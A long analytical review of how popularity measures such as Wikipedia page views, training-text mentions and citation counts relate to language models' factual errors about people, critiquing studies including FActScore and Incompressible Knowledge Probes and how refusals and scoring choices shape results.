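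Researchers still have to test the prediction on people they didn't use to set the cut-off. They should also check whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones among people with similar page views. If it doesn't, it adds nothing to page views, which are free to obtain. Signals from a model can be badly misleading. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) measured how consistently models gave the same answer to differently worded prompts. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used, and were usually wrong. Some signals are also unavailable because companies don't always release token probabilities. Staufer and Morehouse couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Grok-3.

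### People without a Wikipedia article

Most people have no Wikipedia article, so they have no page views or language editions to count. Their search volume is usually zero, a national survey is unlikely to find anyone who knows them, and an entity linker's database may not include them. Name probability can always be computed, but for a private person it mostly reflects how common the name is.

Treating missing popularity data as zero can hide differences in fame. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* gives a popularity of zero to any answer without a Wikipedia page. This matters little in that study because fewer than 1% of the answers lack a page. In a study of private individuals, the same rule would put a professor with thousands of citations in the same group as a retired plumber if neither had a Wikipedia page.

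Researchers can use narrower measures instead. *Head-to-Tail* ranks scholars by the number of works listed for them in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Other studies could use citation counts. News mentions cover more occupations, especially if the search includes the person's profession or town. A professional directory can supply a sample of doctors or lawyers and the correct answers to some questions about them, such as when they qualified, but it doesn't rank them by fame.

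None of these measures works for everyone, and they have no common scale. Five hundred citations and 500 news stories don't represent the same amount of fame, so a researcher should compare scientists with scientists and local politicians with local politicians. Ramirez and Hagen rejected several other measures, including wealth, *Who's Who* entries and Twitter followers, because they were hard to obtain for many people, favoured certain professions or depended on gatekeepers.

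#### Audits of private individuals

Staufer and Morehouse first gave eight models the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented ones, and tested 50 features, from date of birth to net worth. The models' answers were more consistent for the famous names, but even for famous people, accuracy depended heavily on the feature. GPT-5 averaged 93% accuracy on its five best features, which included gender and native language, and 12% on its five worst, which included net worth and step-parents.

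They then recruited 303 residents of the European Union, who entered their own names, chose three features each and supplied the true answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Each feature was tested only about 18 times on average, so some of these percentages may be very uncertain.

GPT-4o could have inferred some of these answers from the names alone, so the result doesn't show that it had learned about these people from its training text. A name often reveals someone's gender and suggests their language. Staufer and Morehouse note that the model correctly predicted blue eyes even though brown is the most common colour worldwide. But blue eyes are much more common in parts of Europe than in the world as a whole, so a European name makes them more likely.

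The prompts also contained hints. Staufer and Morehouse asked the model to complete a word from its first two letters, which came either from the participant's true answer or from a random pair. By their description, every random pair includes a vowel, so a prompt ending in "bl" could come only from a true answer such as "blue" or "blond". They partly corrected for this by comparing the model's response with its response to the same prompt about "This person". A stricter test would give the model the same hints with invented names typical of the participant's country, and count as knowledge of the person only the accuracy above what the model achieves with those names.

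## How far the measures agree, and what disagreement does to the result

The choice of fame measure would hardly matter if every measure ranked people in nearly the same order. Mozafari and colleagues tested this most directly, because they had all the text used to train the OLMo models.

The researchers drew 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, works of art and products at random from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 removed any alias that could mean something else, such as "us" for the United States. The researchers then searched the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for each entity's name and remaining aliases. GPT-4.1 checked only the aliases, so namesakes could still inflate the counts for common names.

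From each list of 5,000, the researchers kept only the 200 entities with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Having the models compare every pair took about 4.8 million prompts for these shorter lists and would have taken about 750 million for the full ones.

They compared the mention counts with page views and with two kinds of judgement by the models themselves. In one, an OLMo model rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three answers. In the other, the model said which of two entities was more popular, and the researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ramirez and Hagen also used for their survey. The results for people were:

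| Rank correlation with mentions | All 400 people | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.820 | 0.557 | 0.003 |
| Ratings, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.729 | 0.480 | 0.082 |
| Ratings, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.758 | 0.126 | 0.204 |
| Pairwise choices, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.823 | 0.533 | 0.146 |
| Pairwise choices, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.837 | 0.602 | 0.137 |

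Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than they follow page views. That may be true, but the paper reports only how well the judgements and the page views each correlate with mentions, not how well they correlate with each other. For people as a whole, the larger model's pairwise choices correlated with mentions only slightly better than page views did (0.837 against 0.820). The gap looks wider among the least-mentioned people, but with 200 people, each of those correlations has a margin of error of about 0.14. The evidence is stronger across all five kinds of entity, because the larger model's choices correlated with mentions better than page views did among the least-mentioned entities of every kind.

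Asking a model for ratings seems a poor way to compare how famous celebrities are. The larger model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.126 among the most-mentioned people, possibly because it gave most of them similar high scores. A pairwise question makes the model pick one of two people even if it would rate them about the same.

### Samples made of extremes

The paper also concludes that mentions and page views agree strongly, based on the figures for all 400 entities of each kind. The figure for people is 0.820, but most of it comes from how the researchers chose the sample.

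Suppose the 200 most-mentioned people in a sample of 400 all have more page views than the 200 least-mentioned, but the order by page views within each half is random. The rank correlation between the two measures is then 0.75, even though they agree only on which half each person belongs to.

The reason is that Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. The ranks from 1 to 400 have an average of 200.5 and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of about 13,333. The lower half has an average rank of 100.5 and the upper half 300.5, so each is 100 places from the middle. The difference between the halves therefore accounts for 100², or 10,000, of the 13,333, which is three-quarters. Only the other quarter depends on the order within the halves. If the halves are completely separate on both measures,

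rho for everyone = 0.75 + 0.25 × the average rho within the halves

For people, the average of 0.557 and 0.003 is 0.28, and adding a quarter of that to 0.75 gives 0.82, the figure in the table. The match suggests that page views separate the two halves almost perfectly, and that few of the 200 most-mentioned people are therefore obscure people with common names. For products, the formula gives 0.83 but the paper reports 0.688, so the two halves must overlap in page views.

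Page views can distinguish someone in the most-mentioned 4% from someone in the least-mentioned 4%, as almost any sensible measure could. The sample contains none of the 4,600 people in between.

The correlations within the halves understate the agreement, because people in a narrow range are hard to put in order. Suppose the logarithms of mentions and page views both follow bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.60 across the whole population. The correlation would be about 0.80 in a sample of the top and bottom 4% by mentions, but only about 0.25 within either extreme alone. A correlation of roughly 0.6 across the full range would therefore be enough to produce figures much like those for people, although real data are less tidy, and agreement was far better at the top than at the bottom.

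Small counts also partly explain the figure of 0.003. If one person has three mentions and another has five, a single web page that lists names can reverse their order. Many people in Wikidata also have no English Wikipedia article, so they have no page views to compare.

Studies of errors can have the same problem. If researchers test 100 celebrities and 100 obscure people, the correlation between fame and error will be stronger than in a sample that includes the people in between. This choice of sample affects the fame slope less. If the error rate falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in fame, leaving out the middle doesn't change that amount.

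### Agreement across the whole range

Zhang and colleagues didn't limit their comparison to extremes, and they found much weaker agreement. They compared three measures for 35,868 entities of all kinds:

- in-degree, the number of facts in their database that have the entity as the answer
- text frequency, the number of times the entity's names appear in a sample of 200,000 English Wikipedia articles
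- page views from human visitors in 2024

The rank correlation was 0.351 between page views and text frequency, 0.308 between in-degree and text frequency, and 0.235 between in-degree and page views. Agreement was strongest at the top, where the United States came first by both in-degree and text frequency. Eight of the ten entities with the highest text frequency were also in the top tenth by in-degree.

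Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. The sample holds about 100 million tokens, roughly one thirty-sixth of the English Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues processed. An entity mentioned 36 times in the full text would appear once in the sample on average, but by chance might appear three times or not at all. The count may also have missed mentions. ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, is the answer to at least 15 facts in the database but was counted only once in the sample. That seems too low, since so many articles on American sport mention the channel.

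Zhang and colleagues also left out the 40% of entities that scored zero on at least one of the three measures. This removed many of the most obscure entities and narrowed the range of scores, which tends to lower correlations. The in-degree results are weak evidence about people, because few people score highly on that measure. The correlation of 0.351 between page views and text frequency is more relevant, but it comes from a mixture of companies, programming languages, cities and people, and the two measures could agree better among people alone.

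### Which measure predicts what models know

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared fame measures by how well they predict models' answers. The paper mainly aims to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, using 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Of these questions, 557 are about Wikidata entities, including universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places, but not people.

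The number of language editions correlated at 0.502 with how often models answered these questions correctly. Li also had English page views for 78 of the questions, and these correlated more strongly, at 0.774. When Li used both measures together, language editions added almost nothing to the prediction (their coefficient was -0.003).

The two correlations come from different sets of questions, which could explain part of the gap between them. The joint test is fairer because it uses the same 78 questions for both, but with so few questions, the true correlation for page views could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.85. The result makes sense for models trained largely on English text, because English page views are closer to how much people discuss an entity in English.

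Fame also helped with some facts much more than with others:

| Language editions | Questions | Names right | Founding or opening years right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Models got names right most often for the most prominent entities, but this pattern did not hold for dates. Li suggests that thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while few give the year it opened. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that mentions of a subject help little if the text rarely gives the fact being asked about.

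### Computer scientists and their citations

Li's other analysis covers 345 computer scientists, sampled by how often other papers cite their work. Li asked the model for each person's research field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them, and invited it to say if it didn't know. Refusals and false answers both count against recognition, so recognition is not simply one minus the error rate.

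Across 140 models, citation counts had a rank correlation of 0.575 with recognition. The h-index, which is 20 for a researcher with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each, correlated about as strongly, at 0.561. Together, the two measures explained about 35% of the variation in recognition. Models recognised researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time and those with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time. Researchers with few citations nearly always had low recognition, but so did some with many citations.

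Li found three likely factors that citations leave out. One is whether the person's name is attached to a widely used tool. Researchers connected with a tool that had its own Wikipedia article, or at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, had recognition rates of 86% or more regardless of citations. Others with similar citation levels averaged 34%. One of Li's examples seems to break this rule, because models recognised a researcher linked to IPFS, a well-known file-sharing system, only 69% of the time. The general idea is still plausible, because a tool's tutorials and documentation may repeat its author's name thousands of times, whereas a paper spreads its author's name mostly through other papers' reference lists.

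The researcher's field mattered too. Models recognised 43 specialists in programming languages 44% of the time and 32 specialists in computer architecture 18% of the time, although the architecture group had slightly more citations on average (3,151 against 2,596). Li suggests that some fields produce more blog posts, courses and tutorials, but didn't measure this.

Common names were the third factor. With citations held constant, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those with distinctive names. A common name could make it harder for a model to connect facts with the right person, or make the question ambiguous, as in PopQA's question about Michael Shelley.

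That second possibility is serious. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked an earlier version of the paper in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that 86 of the 345 names (24.9%) belonged to at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each. They also flagged 45 of the 557 Wikidata questions (8%) as ambiguous. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review before publication.

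The revised paper uses a stricter test of ambiguity, which flags 59 researchers, and leaves them out of its main results. But the recognition analysis still covers 345 people. Some of the citation counts are also wrong. Li found that several researchers with high citation counts whom models hardly ever recognised had been credited with the work of namesakes in chemistry, medicine or atmospheric science. Such mistakes make citations look like a worse predictor of recognition than they are.

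The post mainly criticized the paper's estimates of model size, which changed greatly with the scoring method. The paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, but Sturb and LawrenceC put it at about 1.5 trillion after their corrections. That problem doesn't directly affect the correlations with fame, but the results for tools and fields are still best treated as leads for a more careful study, especially since some fields have only six or seven researchers.

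### How noise weakens the link

Suppose that F, the logarithm of a fame measure, equals X, the logarithm of a person's exposure, plus noise. If the noise is unrelated both to exposure and to Y, the model's errors, its effect on the result is easy to work out:

1. Noise makes F more spread out, but it doesn't change how F varies together with Y. The covariance of F and Y is therefore the same as that of X and Y.
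2. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. So corr(F, Y) = corr(X, Y) × sd(X)/sd(F).
3. By the same reasoning, the covariance of F and X is just the variance of X, so corr(F, X) = sd(X)/sd(F).

Putting these together gives

corr(F, Y) = corr(F, X) × corr(X, Y)

The correlation a study observes is the true one multiplied by the measure's correlation with exposure. The fame slope shrinks even more, because it is multiplied by the square of that correlation. The table shows what happens if exposure really has a correlation of 0.5 with errors (ignoring the minus sign) and a slope of -15 percentage points:

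| Measure's correlation with exposure | Observed correlation | Variation in errors explained | Observed slope | People needed to detect the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 25% | -15 | about 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 16% | -9.6 | about 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 2% | -1.4 | about 350 |

The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level. A study of 100 people with the noisiest measure would probably report that fame makes no difference. A larger sample would detect the link, but the estimated correlation would still be close to 0.15 rather than 0.5.

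One study can therefore report a strong link and another a weak one, for the same model and the same people, just because the second used a noisier measure. The same can happen within a study if the measure is noisier for some people than for others. Among Mozafari and colleagues' least-mentioned people, page views had almost no correlation with mentions. A true correlation of 0.5 in that group would show up as 0.00. Researchers might then conclude that fame stops mattering below some level, when the problem is that their measure doesn't track fame in that group.

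If researchers know how strongly their measure correlates with exposure, they can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by that figure. But the figure has to come from people similar to those in the study. Suppose a study of well-known people observes a correlation of 0.28 between page views and errors. Dividing by 0.557, the figure for the 200 most-mentioned people, gives 0.50. Dividing by 0.820, the figure for the sample of extremes, gives 0.34.

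Researchers without access to training text can roughly estimate how well each of three measures tracks an underlying quantity. If all three reflect the same quantity with unrelated noise, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with that quantity. Zhang and colleagues' figures then put this correlation at √(0.308 × 0.351 / 0.235), or 0.68, for text frequency, 0.52 for page views and 0.45 for in-degree. If the quantity's true correlation with errors were 0.5, a study would find 0.34, 0.26 or 0.23, depending on which measure it used. It is doubtful that all three reflect the same quantity, though, because page views measure attention while text frequency is closer to exposure. If two of the measures also share a source of noise, the method overestimates how well both track the quantity.

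### When the disagreement depends on occupation

Random noise can only make a link look weaker. But fame measures often favour particular kinds of people, and then the result can change in any direction. Here are invented error rates for politicians and athletes, with equal numbers of each among the people with 1,000 monthly page views:

| | 100 views | 1,000 views | 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
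| Politicians | 30% | 10% | – |
| Athletes | – | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Within each occupation, the error rate falls by 20 percentage points for a tenfold rise in page views. When the occupations are pooled, the error rate is 30% at every level of page views. This is because athletes replace politicians in the sample as page views rise, and the higher error rate for athletes cancels out the benefit of fame.

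One explanation would be that politicians have much more text for each reader. Suppose the training text has 100 documents about a politician for every monthly page view, but only one for an athlete:

| | Page views | Documents | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-viewed athletes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| More-viewed athletes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| Less-viewed politicians | 100 | 10,000 | 30% |
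| More-viewed politicians | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

When people are sorted by number of documents, they all fall on the same line, with a slope of -20 points. This relationship disappears completely when they are sorted by page views, and a different mix of people could even make it appear reversed. If the study included only the less-viewed politicians and athletes, the error rate would rise from 30% at 100 views to 50% at 1,000, which would make it look as if fame caused mistakes.

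Harder questions about athletes would produce the same page-view results. Counting documents wouldn't solve that problem, but asking both groups for the same facts, such as date and place of birth, would help. Researchers can then calculate the slope separately for each occupation and average the slopes, if each occupation includes both famous and obscure people.

Differences like this exist even within one profession. Among the computer scientists in Li's study, models recognised specialists in programming languages more than twice as often as specialists in computer architecture with similar citation counts, so a group's average depends on its mix of fields. *KGHaluBench* tries to correct for such differences by using the models' own scores to estimate how hard each type of entity and each relationship is. But it treats all humans as one type, so it does not adjust for occupation.

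### Nationality, language and period

A person's nationality can distort results in the same way, because English page views understate a model's exposure to someone like the Japanese television presenter. If the model can use Japanese text about her to answer in English, including her will lower the error rate among people with few page views and make the fame slope look flatter. The distortion will be smaller if the model can't use that text.

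In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015, which kept occupation and period nearly constant. A program split each biography into single claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. In English, Wikipedia supported 63.2% of the claims about leaders in the Americas, 61.3% for Asia, and 60.7% for both Africa and Europe.

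Those English averages offer little support for the bias towards American and European leaders that Shafayat and colleagues describe, since Europe scored no higher than Africa. The Americas came first in six of the nine languages tested, but the study didn't adjust for fame. The president of the United States and the prime minister of a small island state each count as one leader, so a difference between continents could reflect how famous their leaders are. It could also reflect the length of the Wikipedia articles, because a program can't confirm a true claim that a short article leaves out.

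The language of the question made a larger difference. Wikipedia supported 63.3% of the claims in Spanish and 61.5% of those in English, but only 48.7% of those in Chinese and Korean. These averages cover the same leaders, so fame can't explain the gap. The gap varied by model. Claude 3 Opus scored 70% in English and 43% in Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 58% and 53%. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle the languages more evenly. But if a study asks about each person in their own country's language, an effect of language could still look like an effect of fame, particularly if most of the famous people in the study are from English-speaking countries.

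Most of the evidence on historical periods concerns institutions and places. Li found that models recognised entities 40% of the time if they were founded between 1900 and 1950, compared with 25% if they were founded before 1800 and 26% if they were founded since 2000. The older entities also had fewer language editions, so fame explains part of the difference. Li suggests that models do better on the early twentieth century because it has good records and people have had enough time to write about it.

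A present-day measure of fame can mean different things for people who lived at different times. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name Nobel laureates since 1901, winners of the Oscars for best actor and actress since 1929, and founders of start-up companies. They measured the prize winners' prominence by the number of Google results for each name. Like the Victorian preacher's page views, this count may understate a model's exposure to an actor who won in 1931.

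The study found differences between men and women in GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 did better, but some differences remained, notably in how often it declined to answer. Among Nobel laureates, gender is hard to separate from period because women have won a larger share of the prizes in recent decades. The Oscars largely avoid this problem because nearly every year has one winning actor and one winning actress. Researchers studying fame could similarly choose a well-known and a little-known person from each combination of occupation, country and decade, and ask the model the same questions about both.

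## What counts as an error about a little-known person

The fame slope depends on how researchers count errors as well as on how they measure fame. How they count errors matters most for obscure people, because models often decline to answer questions about them, and the available sources often can't confirm the answers models do give.

### FActScore

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a way of scoring model-written biographies that several later studies have adopted. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia articles, sampling evenly from five fame groups and four world regions. They prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. The models, all now long out of date, were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering.

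A program split each biography into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and paid annotators corrected its mistakes. Scoring whole sentences would have been too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other annotators then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model.

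A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported. A model's score, called its factual precision, is the average score of the biographies it wrote. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could look people up. Earlier studies of short questions had found that accuracy depended much less on fame when models could look facts up. One possible reason for the difference is that a search for an obscure name can return pages about somebody else. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences unrelated to the person, compared with about 1% for the other two models.

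Irrelevant claims also affect what the score means. Of ChatGPT's results, 50.0% were supported claims, 27.5% unsupported claims, 8.3% irrelevant claims and 14.2% refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the share left after excluding refusals, so irrelevant claims lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Without them, ChatGPT would score about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%. Subtracting a FActScore from 100 therefore doesn't give the share of false claims.

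### The five fame groups

Min and colleagues gave each person two numbers: how often an entity linker found the person in Wikipedia, and the page views of the person's article. They used the larger number to assign the person to a fame group. Their appendix refers to five groups but lists only four ranges: "very rare" (below 100), "rare" (100 to 1,000), "medium" (10,000 to 100,000) and "very frequent" (100,000 or more). No listed range covers values between 1,000 and 10,000.

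The text has probably lost part of a line. *LUQ* (2024) used the same method to sort diseases by page views and drew 36 from each group, 180 in total, so there must be five groups. Most likely, "medium" means 1,000 to 10,000 and a "frequent" group above it covers 10,000 to 100,000. The released data can't confirm this because they label people "very rare" and so on without giving the ranges, and the release notes reproduced on ecosyste.ms don't give them either.

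Some of the labels look doubtful. The data list Billy Conigliaro, who played 347 major-league baseball games, as "very rare". That would mean fewer than 100 page views and fewer than 100 mentions in Wikipedia, which seems too low.

Min and colleagues took the larger number because either one can be far too low if the linker misses a person or the article title doesn't match. This corrects a number that is too low but not one that is too high, so if the linker counts another Mary Clark's mentions as Judge Clark's, the error remains.

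It also compares numbers with different units. Mentions are a running total, while page views depend on the period. Here are three of the invented people from earlier, with their backlinks standing in for mentions:

| | Mentions | Views per month | Larger number | Views per year | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Clark | 900 | 60 | 900 | 720 | 900 |
| Footballer | 80 | 400 | 400 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
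| Television contestant | 12 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 |

The judge ranks as more famous than the footballer when views are counted monthly. Counting them yearly reverses their order and moves the footballer up a group, although nothing about either person has changed. Averaging the logarithms of the two numbers would avoid this, because changing the period would then raise everybody's score by the same amount.

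Taking the maximum also makes the upper groups more mixed than the lowest one. Everyone in the lowest group has few readers and few mentions, but a person can reach an upper group with many readers or many mentions alone. The contestant is in the same group as somebody with 40,000 mentions, though a model's training data probably contains much less about her. If exposure matters more than attention, people like her raise the error rate in the upper groups, and errors appear to fall less steeply with fame.

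### Refusals

FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, so it declined to write about 26 of the 183 people. Each fame group has about 37 people. If all 26 were in the most obscure group, the figure of 16% would be based on only 11 biographies. The refusals were probably more spread out, but a group's score means little without the share of its people the model wrote about.

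Refusals can hide a fame slope completely. Suppose that a model writes about 95 of 100 famous people but only 25 of 100 obscure ones, because it declines whenever it knows little. Each biography has 30 claims, of which 27 are true:

| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| People asked about | 100 | 100 |
| Biographies written | 95 | 25 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| True claims per person asked about | 25.7 | 6.8 |
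| False claims per person asked about | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The model's precision is the same for famous and obscure people, but it makes almost four times as many false claims per person asked about when the people are famous. If the developer then trains it to answer every time, and only 20% of its claims about the other 75 obscure people are true, its precision for obscure people falls to 37.5%. Precision then rises steeply with fame, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

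*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the same effect, on short questions about all kinds of subjects. Llama 3.1 8B declined 81.2% of the questions and was right on 18.1% of those it attempted. After one kind of extra training, it declined 85.1% and was right on 21.5% of those it attempted. The share of all questions it got right barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

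Researchers also have to decide how to score a response that contains no claims to check. Amatya and colleagues gave such responses a precision of zero. As a result, a model that replied in a word or two had a precision of 10% on a set of general requests for facts. Leaving out the responses without claims raised its precision to 78%.

The software that Min and colleagues released doesn't check for refusals unless the user turns that feature on. By default, it can treat "I have no information about her" as a biography and check it against Wikipedia. It also lowers the score of any biography with fewer than ten claims, so a model that gave only five facts about Judge Clark, all true, would be penalized for brevity. Both settings lower the scores for obscure people, while excluding refusals tends to raise them. Two studies can therefore score the same responses with "FActScore" and report different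 relationships between fame and accuracy.

#### Answers about something else

Some models write that they have no information about a person and then continue the answer anyway. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it might have no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, who conserves Māori textiles, it wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa.

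The scoring program in that study, VeriScore, checks claims against web search results and counts a true claim as correct even if it isn't about the person. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of long biographies by four to seven percentage points. FActScore's annotators would have marked those claims as irrelevant and counted them against the model. If models add irrelevant claims mainly when they know little about a person, VeriScore will show a smaller accuracy gap between famous and little-known people than FActScore does.

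### Thin reference pages

FActScore's "not supported" label covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention, which may be true. An obscure person's article is usually short, so a true claim about that person is more likely to be missing from it.

Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in the two most obscure groups and found that three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia didn't mention but Google Books listed.

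This is too few to explain the fall in ChatGPT's precision. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about the most obscure people were true, its precision for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. With a sample of 30, the real share of unsupported claims that are true could be as high as about 26%, but that would still raise precision to only about 38%, less than half the figure for the most famous people.

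Amatya and colleagues found a much larger gap in October 2026. They checked the same biographies twice, once against web search results and once against each person's Wikipedia article. For Llama 3.1 8B without extra training, precision (the share of claims supported) was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia.

The two studies report different shares, so comparing them requires a conversion. On average, Llama's biographies had about 28 claims, of which the web supported 12.0 and Wikipedia 5.5. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so the web supported 6.5 of the about 22 claims that Wikipedia didn't. That is roughly 29%, compared with 10% for FActScore.

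Part of the difference probably comes from how the claims were checked. Min and colleagues used human readers, while Amatya and colleagues used a program that searched the article in 25-word passages and could miss support spread over several sentences. Irrelevant claims explain little of the difference, since they make up only 1.4 of the 12 web-supported claims per biography. The study doesn't divide people by fame, so it shows that Wikipedia omits many true claims, but not that it omits more of them for little-known people.

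*LLMpedia* (2026) comes closer to showing that. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory on subjects of all kinds, and the researchers counted false and unverifiable claims separately. As the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article fell from 100% to 51%, the share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the share of false claims stayed below 2%. In a random sample, 68.4% of claims about subjects with a Wikipedia article were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. The error rate for these subjects is therefore about 32% if unverifiable claims count as errors and under 2% if researchers exclude them.

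Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model is wrong. Some unverifiable claims are surely inventions, which are hardest to detect when no source contradicts them. But a follow-up on the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), warns that a verdict of "insufficient" does not mean false. A study of obscure people should report both figures, since the true error rate must lie between the rate that counts none of the unverifiable claims as errors and the rate that counts all of them.

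A person's nationality also affects how thoroughly Wikipedia covers them. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) found that Wikipedia's information about politicians was precise but often left out early jobs, appointments held at the same time and officials from smaller countries. A program that searched news archives and government records found much more. If a model correctly named a junior post once held by a minister from a small country, a check against Wikipedia could count the answer as an error.

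Automatic checking can also undercount errors about obscure people. Min and colleagues built programs to replace their annotators, and several of these programs accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, and the researchers attribute the mistake to the association between his name and a nationality. A model with no information about Oboh is likely to make the same mistake as the program checking it, and the program would then miss the error.

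### Errors with and without a basis

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between associated and unassociated hallucinations. Its example of an associated hallucination is a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is wrong but draws on a real connection, since Obama lived there and many documents name both. Its example of an unassociated hallucination is a model wrongly saying that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, which is a guess.

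To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model from using the words of the subject's name when it chose its answer, then measured how much the probabilities of the possible next words changed. A large change means that the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This cut-off is demanding because many correct answers must also fall below the average, so some "unassociated" errors may still depend weakly on the name.

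They applied the test to 12,293 questions built from Wikidata facts and divided the subjects into three groups by monthly page views. The results for Llama 3 8B, which don't separate people from other subjects, were:

| Share of all answers | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

The overall error rate falls from 95% for little-known people to 48% for famous ones, but associated errors, such as giving the wrong city from a person's life, become 14 times as common. Their share of all errors grows from about 1% to 29%. Counting only associated errors would therefore make models look worse on famous people.

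The difference also affects refusals. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of the model to refuse when it would make an unassociated error, and it refused 82% of the time. A version trained to refuse when it would make an associated error refused only 33% of the time, probably because associated errors look much like correct answers in the model's internal activity.

As a rough illustration, suppose that one model had both refusal rates, that these rates were the same in every group, and that the model never refused a question it would have answered correctly. Errors would fall from 95% to about 18% of all questions about the least-viewed subjects, and from 48% to about 16% for the most-viewed, so the gap would shrink from 47 points to about 2. But among the questions the model still answered, it would be wrong 78% of the time about the least-viewed subjects and 23% about the most-viewed.

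### Precision and recall

FActScore measures the share of a model's claims that have support, but not recall, which is the share of the facts in a reference source that the model gives. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both in *Beyond Questions*. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, then compared the lists with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents.

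One of their tests, which covers entities of all kinds, divides the subjects by number of Wikidata statements, with 200 subjects in each group:

| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
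| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 does better on popular subjects by both measures, as is usual. GPT-5.4 gives more of the known facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements about them is supported. Judged by precision alone, it would seem to make more errors about popular subjects. Its precision is about seven percentage points lower for them, with a margin of error of about six points, so the difference could be quite small.

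The prompt may have caused the fall, because it suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that lists only five facts can list the ones it is most likely to get right. In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers. GPT-5.4's precision was 66% with the fewest suggested facts and between 52% and 55% with many more. The suggested number of facts made a larger difference than popularity did.

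FActScore has a milder version of this problem. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, where models tend to give the person's nationality and profession. If a model writes 40 claims about a novelist and eight about Judge Clark, the novelist's score includes details that are harder to get right, which may be missing from the judge's. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only the first eight claims about each.

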